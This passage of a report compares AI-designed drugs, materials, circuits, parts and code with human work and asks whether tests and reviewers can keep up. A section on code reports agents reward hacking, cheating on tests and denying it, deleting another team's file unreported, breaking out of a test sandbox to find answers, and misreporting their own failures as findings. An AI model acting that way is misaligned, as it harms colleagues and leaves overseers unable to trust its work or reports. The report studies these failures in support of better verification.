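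At the start of 2026, no US federal law required every company selling synthetic DNA to screen its orders. The UK's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but these have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. Many sellers screen anyway through an industry association. Under a voluntary system, even with better screening software, a customer turned away by one company can look for a less careful one.

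A record of a sequence's origin could still help investigators in an emergency. In *Science* in 2024, the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church proposed that companies log every sequence they synthesise in a secure repository for this purpose. The log would cover both human and AI designs, and it would record who ordered each sequence, which is far easier to establish than which software helped to write it.

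### Would extra checks have caught more?

No obvious check aimed only at AI designs would have saved the two leukaemia patients or kept NL-201 out of trials. A longer animal study might have revealed something about SGR-2921, but the reason to require one would have been the drug's effects, not the software used to design it. The clinical record so far contains no harm that existing trials could not detect because AI had designed the drug. AI-discovered molecules have also done at least as well as others in phase I, where an unsafe design is most likely to be detected. An extra trial for all of them would cost millions of dollars per drug and delay the good ones, without testing for any particular risk.

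Supporters of extra checks can fairly answer that the record is too small to be reassuring. With only ten phase II results, AI-discovered drugs could still be much worse than others. Different companies also train their models on many of the same public databases, so an error in the data could affect several drugs. Regulators already require monitoring of patients after approval, which would probably find such a pattern sooner if drug makers recorded which tools they had used.

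The case for more scrutiny is much stronger if AI also replaces some of the tests. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs, partly by using computer models that predict toxicity. This is reasonable because animal results often fail to carry over to people. But if one model designs an antibody and another model trained on similar data judges it safe, both may make the same mistake, and the first independent test would be in a human volunteer. AI-designed drugs have so far gone through conventional tests, so their results can't show how safe it would be to replace some of those tests with AI.

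## How AI-designed materials, circuits and parts have performed

In November 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, reported that its robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. AI software did one of the usual tests, identifying the products. Within months other chemists had reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

### Predicted crystals

On the same day, Google DeepMind published the predictions of GNoME, a model that proposes crystal structures. The researchers counted a crystal as stable if a physics calculation showed that no mixture of other compounds of the same elements would have lower energy. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) counts 381,000 new stable crystals, or 421,000 including those already known. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023)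 reports that GNoME could also predict crystals of five or six elements after learning from crystals of four at most. DeepMind's researchers rechecked some of the predictions with a second type of calculation, and about 85% of those still came out stable.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten of the crystals at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. This suggests that at least three-quarters of the whole list would also match known structures this closely.

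One cause was the way GNoME's calculations treat similar elements. In one predicted crystal, terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. The two metals carry the same charge and are almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random across both sets of positions (called disorder), making it an ordinary member of a known family. The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, so they leave out the effect of heat, which favours mixing.

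Cheetham and Seshadri also found that 41,667 entries, about 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. They had not yet found a strikingly novel compound, but they expected the list to contain some and thought its chemical formulas were generally credible.

Automated checks have since tested the novelty of GNoME's list on a larger scale. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, searched a sample of 50,000 entries and found that 0.73% were ordered versions of disordered compounds already on record. Their result differs from Cheetham and Seshadri's because they looked only for known compounds of the same elements, while the two chemists also accepted a match if, say, the known compound had lanthanum where the entry had actinium. *Computed materials proposals depart from the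 structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) supports both findings. Among 5,000 of GNoME's published entries, only 3.6% had the same set of elements as any compound reported since 1980, but 77% combined their elements in familiar proportions. The typical entry is therefore a new combination of elements in a familiar kind of structure, and chemists have long found new compounds by the same sort of substitution.

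Yamazaki and colleagues call their 0.73% a lower bound, because nobody can match an entry to a disordered compound that no laboratory has made yet. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports a different test, which suggests that the true share is higher. The researchers calculated the energy needed to swap similar atoms between positions. In 18 of 23 GNoME entries, but none of ten real crystals, this energy was so low that the atoms would mix at room temperature. The researchers picked the 23 because they already looked suspicious, so the result doesn't give a rate for the whole list.

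A reviewer looking at one crystal at a time could easily miss this failure mode, because each one is plausible by itself, but it is clear across the whole batch. Artificial ordering makes a crystal less symmetrical, and about a third of GNoME's crystals belong to four low-symmetry types that are rare among real crystals. This supports the earlier suggestion that reviewers should examine many outputs of one tool together.

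### The robotic laboratory

The Berkeley laboratory, called the A-Lab, then tried to make the predicted compounds. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the work in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They chose 58 targets that the Materials Project, a public database, listed as theoretical, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's predictions. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays, which produces a pattern of peaks that can identify a crystal. Software compared this pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal and changed the recipe if the attempt had failed.

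Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through the published patterns for *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. The A-Lab had classed 36 products as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the sample. The critics found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of them, and several had more than one:

| Error | Products affected, of 36 |
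|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already on record | 3 |

Some of these errors were easy to see. An ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel should have produced extra peaks, but the measured pattern had none. Other errors were almost impossible to detect with this test. One compound, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow, contains tin and antimony, which scatter X-rays almost identically. Its catch rate c was therefore close to zero, whether a person or a program read the pattern.

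Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software had analysed the patterns at "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He posted further data supporting the results and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

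In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, the team reports that it reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, so the corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets. It explains that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team also changed the paper's title, which had been *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

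The A-Lab team and its critics now largely agree that the A-Lab paper doesn't establish 41 compounds new to science. They still count successes differently, because the team accepts a partly disordered version of a target compound and the critics don't. Using the same X-ray patterns, the team judges that the software was right about nine times in ten, while the critics judge that it was nearly always wrong.

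Yamazaki and colleagues have since automated part of the critics' work. Their program found a known disordered version for 21 of 35 A-Lab successes, including three that Leeman and colleagues had suspected but not found. Anyone can run such a check on any claimed discovery, whoever made it. Supporters of the same-test view say new failure modes should be handled this way.

The check would also have helped Microsoft, whose researchers used a generative model, MatterGen, to propose new materials and made one of them, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, to show that the method worked. Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the oxide is a slight variation on a compound first reported in 1971. That compound was in the reference data Microsoft used to check for novelty. The published analysis also implied that the crystal's atoms did not vibrate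 at all, which is impossible, but *Nature*'s reviewers let it through. Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen compound that was already known, apart from some iron oxides that Microsoft's team had described as probably disordered.

People announce doubtful materials without help from AI. In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that the compound LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Other laboratories showed within weeks that an impurity could explain the measurements. A misidentified crystal seldom harms anyone, but it wastes laboratory time and can make the next model less accurate if it gets into the training data.

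### A stricter test

A laboratory test gives a better idea of how often such predictions work. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (November 2026) report trying to make 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly so. These databases are separate from GNoME but rely on the same kind of physics calculation.

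| What formed | Of 34 |
|---|---|
| The predicted compound, in the predicted structure or another ordered one | 8 |
| A disordered version of it or another random mixture | 11 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team couldn't identify | 4 |

Three of the eight had been reported before, and only three were new by the strictest definition. For three of the 11 disordered products, the X-ray data fitted the predicted ordered structure equally well.

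A chemist could have avoided many of these failures with a few computational checks. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. Eleven of the 34 compounds met three conditions: they were listed as stable in one database, a separate model gave them a low chance of disorder, and a simulation of their vibrations showed no instability. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team worked out this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds.

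No study has compared AI predictions with chemists' own proposals on the same task. The nearest figures come from earlier projects in which people chose where to search and used calculations to pick candidates. One group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, while another made none of 15 from combinations of elements that had no known compounds. As with drugs, success seems to depend heavily on how much people already know about the area.

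### Antennas and radio chips

Because engineers can measure what a finished device does, they have accepted circuit designs that nobody would have drawn. The three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006, carried antennas that look like bent paper clips. Engineers designed them with an evolutionary algorithm, which generated random wire shapes, simulated how well each would send and receive signals, and repeatedly altered the best ones. The algorithm was not a trained model, so it falls outside this report's definition of an AI design tool, but it raised the same question about trusting a strange design.

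Hornby, Lohn and Linden, who developed the antenna, reported that their first evolved designs outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. In one comparison, a pair of the contractor's antennas was 38% efficient, while a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new antenna in less than a month. NASA built, tested and approved it for flight. Few designs have been compared so directly with human work, although the team that reported this comparison had also developed the evolved antennas.

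In December 2024, researchers at Princeton University reported using AI to design chips for high-frequency wireless signals. They trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal on a chip would affect a signal, then used it to search for patterns with the required behaviour. The resulting layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the project's leader, Kaushik Sengupta, said in the university's announcement. He also warned that some of the designs have faults that people still have to correct. The published measurements come from the few chips that the team chose to manufacture, so they don't show what share of designs failed.

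An engineer can approve such a layout without understanding it because the laws of electromagnetism are well known and a standard simulation can check the design before anyone makes it. Engineers then only have to measure the finished chip over a limited range of frequencies. Not understanding the layout matters more if something goes wrong later, because an engineer who doesn't know why it works will struggle to repair it.

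### Chip layouts and hardware code

Google's method for arranging the large blocks on a chip, now called AlphaChip, led to a longer dispute. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the method produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that an optimisation technique from the 1980s and commercial software generally did better. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not first trained the model on earlier chips and had used far less computing power.

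Google says it has used AlphaChip in three generations of its own AI chips, and that the wires in the blocks AlphaChip laid out were 3% to 6% shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers. This is one of the few direct comparisons with human designers, but it comes from the company that makes the tool. The dispute over AlphaChip is about quality and speed, not danger. Every layout has to pass the same checks on timing and manufacturing rules before production, whether software or a person arranged the blocks.

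Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, usually in a language called Verilog. In 2025 Nvidia researchers published *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, a set of 783 tasks written by experienced hardware engineers. The best AI model solved no more than 34% of the code-writing tasks at the first attempt. The models tested date from early 2025, and current ones probably do much better. The researchers gave no score for human engineers.

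Human chip designers also make mistakes, and existing checks let many of them through to manufacture. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of custom chip projects got a working chip from the first manufacturing run. That figure can't be compared with the 34%, which measures first attempts at a small task rather than whole chips after months of checking.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a design change is correct instead of relying on tests of samples. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. The engineers accepted the change after verification confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. For a circuit of that kind, software can often prove that the old and new versions give the same output for every possible input, so engineers can judge the change's correctness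 without knowing whether a human or an AI made it. This kind of proof applies only to changes meant to preserve a circuit's behaviour. DeepMind also noted that standard chip-design software would have found the same simplification at a later stage.

### Mechanical parts

The most favourable report on generated parts comes from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where the engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial generative software to design brackets and mounts. In a 2023 NASA article, he reported that the parts can weigh up to two-thirds less than conventional ones, and that their highest stresses are almost ten times lower than in parts designed by an expert human. He added that without human review the algorithm sometimes makes structures too thin, though the article doesn't include a figure for how often this happens.

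In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization*, Mazé and Ahmed (2023) used generative models to design flat parts that would carry given loads with a limited amount of material. Nearly half of an earlier model's designs could not be made as one part because some of the material was disconnected from the rest. About 6% of their own model's designs had this flaw. Its parts were on average about 4% more flexible than those from a conventional optimisation program under the kinds of load it had been trained on, and about 18% more flexible under unfamiliar loads. A program can detect disconnected pieces at once, and a stress calculation will reveal the extra flexibility.

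Language models have had trouble with the drawings and calculations that engineers use to check parts. *SoM-1K* (2025) tested eight models on 1,065 problems on the strength of materials, many with diagrams of beams and loads. The best model got 56.6% right. Models often did better with a written description of the diagram than with the diagram itself, which suggests that misreading the diagrams caused many of the errors. *DesignQA* (2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested models on the rules of a student racing-car competition. They struggled to find the relevant rules and analyse drawings. Wrong dimensions are a common result of such errors, as in the AI-drafted drawings that the engineer in the ethics case barely reviewed. Newer models are probably more accurate.

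These studies compare the models with one another, an answer key or another program, so they don't show how often practising engineers would make the same mistakes. There also seems to be no published count of how often generated parts have failed in use or how often their designers left out a load.

Omitting a load from the specification may be more dangerous for a generated part than for a conventional one. Suppose an engineer asks for a bracket to hold a 20-kilogram pump and forgets that mechanics will sometimes stand on it. A human designer would probably draw a solid block with more metal than the pump needs, so the bracket might survive. An optimiser removes any metal the listed loads don't require, including the metal that would have supported the mechanic.

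### Misplaced trust before AI

The engineers of the Sleipner A platform, whose base sank in 1991, had made a comparable mistake with ordinary software. Their computer model understated the stress on the walls of the triangular shafts between the base's large concrete cells, so they reinforced the walls with too little steel. Seawater filled the shafts, and the pressure on the walls rose as the base went down, until one wall failed. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65.

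Most of the checks that might have caught the mistake started from the same wrong stresses. For the replacement, the engineers went back to older calculation methods that did not depend on the computer model. The new platform went into service in 1993.

The checks on a generated bracket could miss the forgotten mechanic in much the same way. If the stress analysis uses the same list of loads as the generator, the bracket will pass. To catch the mistake, someone has to ask what else might happen to the bracket, or test it under loads that weren't on the list.

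## Whether tests and reviewers can keep up

Software tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for, and a coding agent makes this worse by revising its code until the tests pass. Reviewers are supposed to catch what the tests miss, but they now have much more code to read.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers would take

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. A model submits a patch for each one, and a program scores the patch by running tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

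The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore scaled the results so that 68% counted as 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejections were about style or the project's conventions, and a patch with those faults can still work. Other rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke something else, and the tests had missed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than the model before it, but it also produced more patches that passed without doing the main job. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality.

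The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Each had one attempt, while the human patches had already been through rounds of comments, and a maintainer might have recognised an old human patch. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The newest model tested dates from September 2025. The human score is based on only 47 patches, so the true figure could be from about 54% to 80%. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

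METR's earlier comparison used 18 much harder tasks, where the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later one. METR's own staff reviewed the patches and found that none of those that passed the tests was ready to merge without changes.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects often come with one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for one of 27 issues.

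### Why an optimiser finds the loopholes

Suppose the tests for a refund program check the amounts it returns for two orders. A program that calculates every refund correctly will pass, but so will one that gets only those two right, or one that recognises the two test orders and returns the expected amounts. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that a program will calculate other refunds correctly.

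Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If passing the tests earns the reward, the training also strengthens any shortcut that passes them. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking.

An agent can also find a loophole without any such habit, simply by trying often enough. If a wrong patch has a chance q of passing by accident, the chance that at least one of k independent wrong attempts passes is

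1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 1%, a single wrong attempt has a 1% chance of passing, but 50 wrong attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. The same formula applies to a person who keeps trying, but few programmers make 50 attempts in a morning.

The US standards agency NIST says that a scoring method has to capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming. It says this is especially hard with agents, because they can run code, which gives them many unintended ways to finish a task.

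People game tests as well. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, on 1 December 2026. One part of it measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Anyone who checked only the free space would have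 approved the work.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so knowing which model wrote a patch is much more informative than knowing only that AI wrote it. That favours the tool-approval view over a flat rule for all AI work. These rates wouldn't carry over to a real project, though, because many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut. Gray Swan also gives no rate for people doing the same tasks.

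Instructions and teammates' behavior also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The next agent may therefore learn to cheat from a rejected patch that stays in the shared record.

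Asking the agent doesn't settle the matter. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five leading models had all cheated when it tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it (Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026)). The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)).

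*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating on code tests by altering the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version built from SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests from the models cut the cheating to almost nothing. A team can likewise hold some tests back, or measure the program under conditions it has not been run under, as the Virginia researchers did. Both methods get harder when the tool has access to everything the team has.

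### More designs than anyone can read

In a hypothetical example, a team receives 100 designs, 5% of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 80% of the faults. The team then starts using an AI design tool and receives 1,000 designs. The same reviewers, working the same hours, now catch 40% of the faults.

| Designs | Faulty | Faults caught | Faults that escape | Faulty share of accepted designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
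| 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 30 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 15 | 1.5% |

In the last row, the tool makes half as many mistakes per design as people did, but 15 faults escape instead of one. To get back to one, the reviewers would have to catch 96% of the faults, a larger share than they caught when they had ten times as long for each design.

Suppose the team has 100 hours to review 1,000 designs. If it spends six minutes on each, as in the middle row, 30 faults escape. If it instead reads 100 randomly chosen designs properly and accepts the other 900 unread, 46 escape. If it can pick out the riskiest 100, and they contain half of the faults, 30 escape, the same as from skimming everything. Choosing by risk is then better only if the faults in those 100 designs are also the ones that do the most damage, as they probably would be in payment or login code. The team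 can also reject whatever it has no time to read. If it reads 100 designs at random and rejects the rest, one fault escapes, but the team loses about 855 sound designs.

Nobody has measured a real team's catch rate falling from 80% to 40% after it adopted AI, but several findings suggest a decline. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used data on more than 10,000 developers to compare teams by how much they used AI. Developers on the teams that used AI most merged 98% more pull requests, and their pull requests spent 91% longer in review. The extra time could come from more careful reading, but a longer queue seems more likely.

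An older study suggests how quickly people can review code effectively. In 2006 SmartBear, which sells code review software, analysed 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco. Reviewers who read faster than about 450 lines an hour found fewer faults than average in 87% of cases, and they did worse when they had more than about 400 lines to read at once. At 450 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about nine hours a day to check the work of an agent that writes 4,000 lines a day.

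From 2019, the maintainers of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, paid people who reported security holes, and the scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then they began to receive reports written with AI that convincingly described faults that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that the share of reports that described real faults had fallen from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. Three or four people worked on each report, sometimes for hours. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026.

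A few months later the junk had mostly stopped, but Stenberg now complained that he was getting more reports than ever, and that they were good. The Linux kernel's security team went through the same change. Willy Tarreau, one of its members, wrote in spring 2026 that the team used to get two or three reports a week and now got five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. In May, Torvalds complained that the security list had become almost unmanageable, partly because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. The kernel team deals with invented reports by requiring a program that triggers the bug, but someone still has to spend time on each true report.

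### What a tired or trusting reviewer misses

Better designs can make reviewers worse at finding the faults that remain. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has approved 99 good patches in a row expects the next one to be good. If the same effect occurs in code review, halving the defect rate will reduce the number of faults that reviewers miss by less than half.

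Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and records how many they catch. A software team could plant known faults in the same way to measure what share it catches.

Trust in the tool has a similar effect. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions apparently from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. A reviewer who has an agent's confident summary next to its code is in much the same position, although the radiologists were classifying images, not reading designs.

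Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review code containing a vulnerability. Those asked to look for security problems were about eight times as likely to find it. Giving them a detailed checklist as well did not measurably improve their results. So asking reviewers to check how code handles outside input would probably help them more than labeling the code as AI-generated.

### AI as the reviewer

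Models can review work that people don't have time to read. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more planted bugs than programmers paid to review the same code. For naturally occurring bugs, judges preferred the model's comments 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often when a person worked with it.

Models have since become much better at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it, and plenty of people had read that code. Any team that cares about security would now be foolish not to check its patches with a strong model, including those that people wrote.

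A reviewing model adds less when it misses the same faults that others miss. In the illustration, human reviewers missed 30 faults in 1,000 designs. A model that caught 70% of those would leave nine. If it came from the same family as the model that wrote the designs and caught only 30%, 21 would remain. If it also raised a false alarm on 5% of the sound designs, the reviewers would have about 48 false alarms to look into.

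AI designers and AI reviewers will probably make some of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. People also make the same mistakes as each other. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 students and graduates independently write the same program and ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Reviewers from different backgrounds provide some protection, as does a different type of check, such as running the code.

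*ImpossibleBench* offers some evidence on how well AI reviewers catch shortcuts that look deliberate. Models checking for cheating caught most of it in short programming exercises but missed a good deal more in longer changes from real projects, where a shortcut is easier to justify.

A model may also be biased when it judges its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so. Removing the author's name may not help, since Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models can often recognise their own writing, and those better at recognising it favoured it more.

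The bias matters because a company that lets a model choose between a human design and an AI design may think it is testing both the same way. Using a model to report possible faults, which someone can check, is safer than letting its preference decide.

The Center for AI Safety had a related difficulty with freelance jobs. The Decoder reports that the team tried to replace its human evaluators with AI judges and concluded that it couldn't. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that, when asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator. Someone had to open the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show to find out that it was crude and misshapen.

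Models can misjudge their own work even when there is nothing to gain. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October report on how well models do the work of the research group Epoch AI, describes a pilot experiment by GPT-6 Astra. The model set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person would still have had to find and fix mistakes in every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two models and four others had also fallen short of Epoch's standard for its employees. Epoch did hand over one job, making basic charts, after Claude Fable 5.1 got most of them right on the first attempt. This is the tool-approval view applied on a small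 scale, to a task where a bad result is easy to spot and redo.

### Proofs

A few properties can be checked without human judgment. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and their proofs. It breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the rules. If every step does, the statement is true, whether a professor wrote the proof or a model produced it on the ten-thousandth attempt. In the formula for repeated attempts, q is effectively zero, so repeated attempts do no harm. Anyone relying on the proof should still have Lean list the assumptions it uses, because an unfinished proof can contain a placeholder for a missing step.

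The remaining risk is in the statement. Suppose a programmer wants a function f that sorts lists and asks for a proof that

for every list x, f(x) is in order.

If the only requirement for a sorting function f is that f(x) be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is in order. The programmer also has to require that f(x) contain exactly the items of x, each the same number of times. Any function proved to meet both conditions sorts correctly. Similarly, a program that never pays refunds satisfies the rule "No refund ever goes to a closed account."

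People have proved important software correct for years. In 2009, a team in Sydney finished a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took many years of work and about 200,000 lines, for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs, but in the CompCert compiler they found bugs only in the parts without a proof. Similarly, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems for running software across several computers, all of them in the assumptions, the specifications or the surrounding code.

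AI is making proofs much easier to write. Early in 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how Claude had translated the compression library zlib into Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, then tested the result with random inputs. The tests found no faults in the proved code, but they crashed an unproved part that reads archive files and exposed a memory fault in Lean's own supporting software.

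Most software won't get a proof that it does everything right, because nobody can write down everything that a shopping site should do. Smaller properties can be checked more widely. The Rust compiler rejects any program, whoever wrote it, that could make certain memory errors, unless the programmer explicitly switches off the check for a piece of code. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers moved new code to languages with this protection. Amazon has gone further for Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may see what. Its engineers proved properties of a version written in Lean, then compared the working version with it on millions of random inputs.

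Proofs can't verify drugs, because a proof derives one exact statement from others, and nobody has an exact description of a human body to start from. A researcher could prove that a molecule binds to a protein in a mathematical model of both, but the proof would not show whether the model is right or what else the molecule does in a liver. Similarly, a proof that the bracket can carry the listed loads does not account for the mechanic.

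### When origin stops mattering

Clinical trials can make it almost irrelevant who designed a drug, much as a proof does for a sorting function. In a standard phase III trial, a drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Regulators have traditionally wanted two such trials, which cuts the chance to about one in 1,600. Suppose 10% of one company's drugs work and 30% of another's, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Among the drugs that pass both trials, about 0.7% of the first company's and 0.2% of the second's would be useless.

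A trial settles only what it measures. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often preceded sudden death. But when a trial counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on placebo.

| Check | Can a design pass without doing its job? | Is origin still a useful clue after a pass? |
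|---|---|---|
| Proof of the right statement | Only in ways the statement leaves out | No, for what the statement covers |
| Measuring a finished part over its whole working range | Only outside that range | Hardly |
| Large trials that measure patients' health | Rarely, apart from rare or late harms | Hardly |
| Tests that the tool can't see | Sometimes | Yes, somewhat |
| Tests that the tool can see | Often, depending on the tool | Yes |
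| Review by a person | Yes, and more often when there is more to read | Yes |
| Review by a model | Yes, especially if a similar model made the design | Yes, including which model made it |

Teams check ordinary software mostly with the methods in the last four rows, but for the payment patch they can also prove that no refund goes to a closed account and that every open account gets what it is owed, and leave the error messages to a reviewer. If an agent writes the code, the proof and the statement being proved, the reviewer should read the statement first, because it may be only ten lines long and no tool can check that it matches what the company meant.
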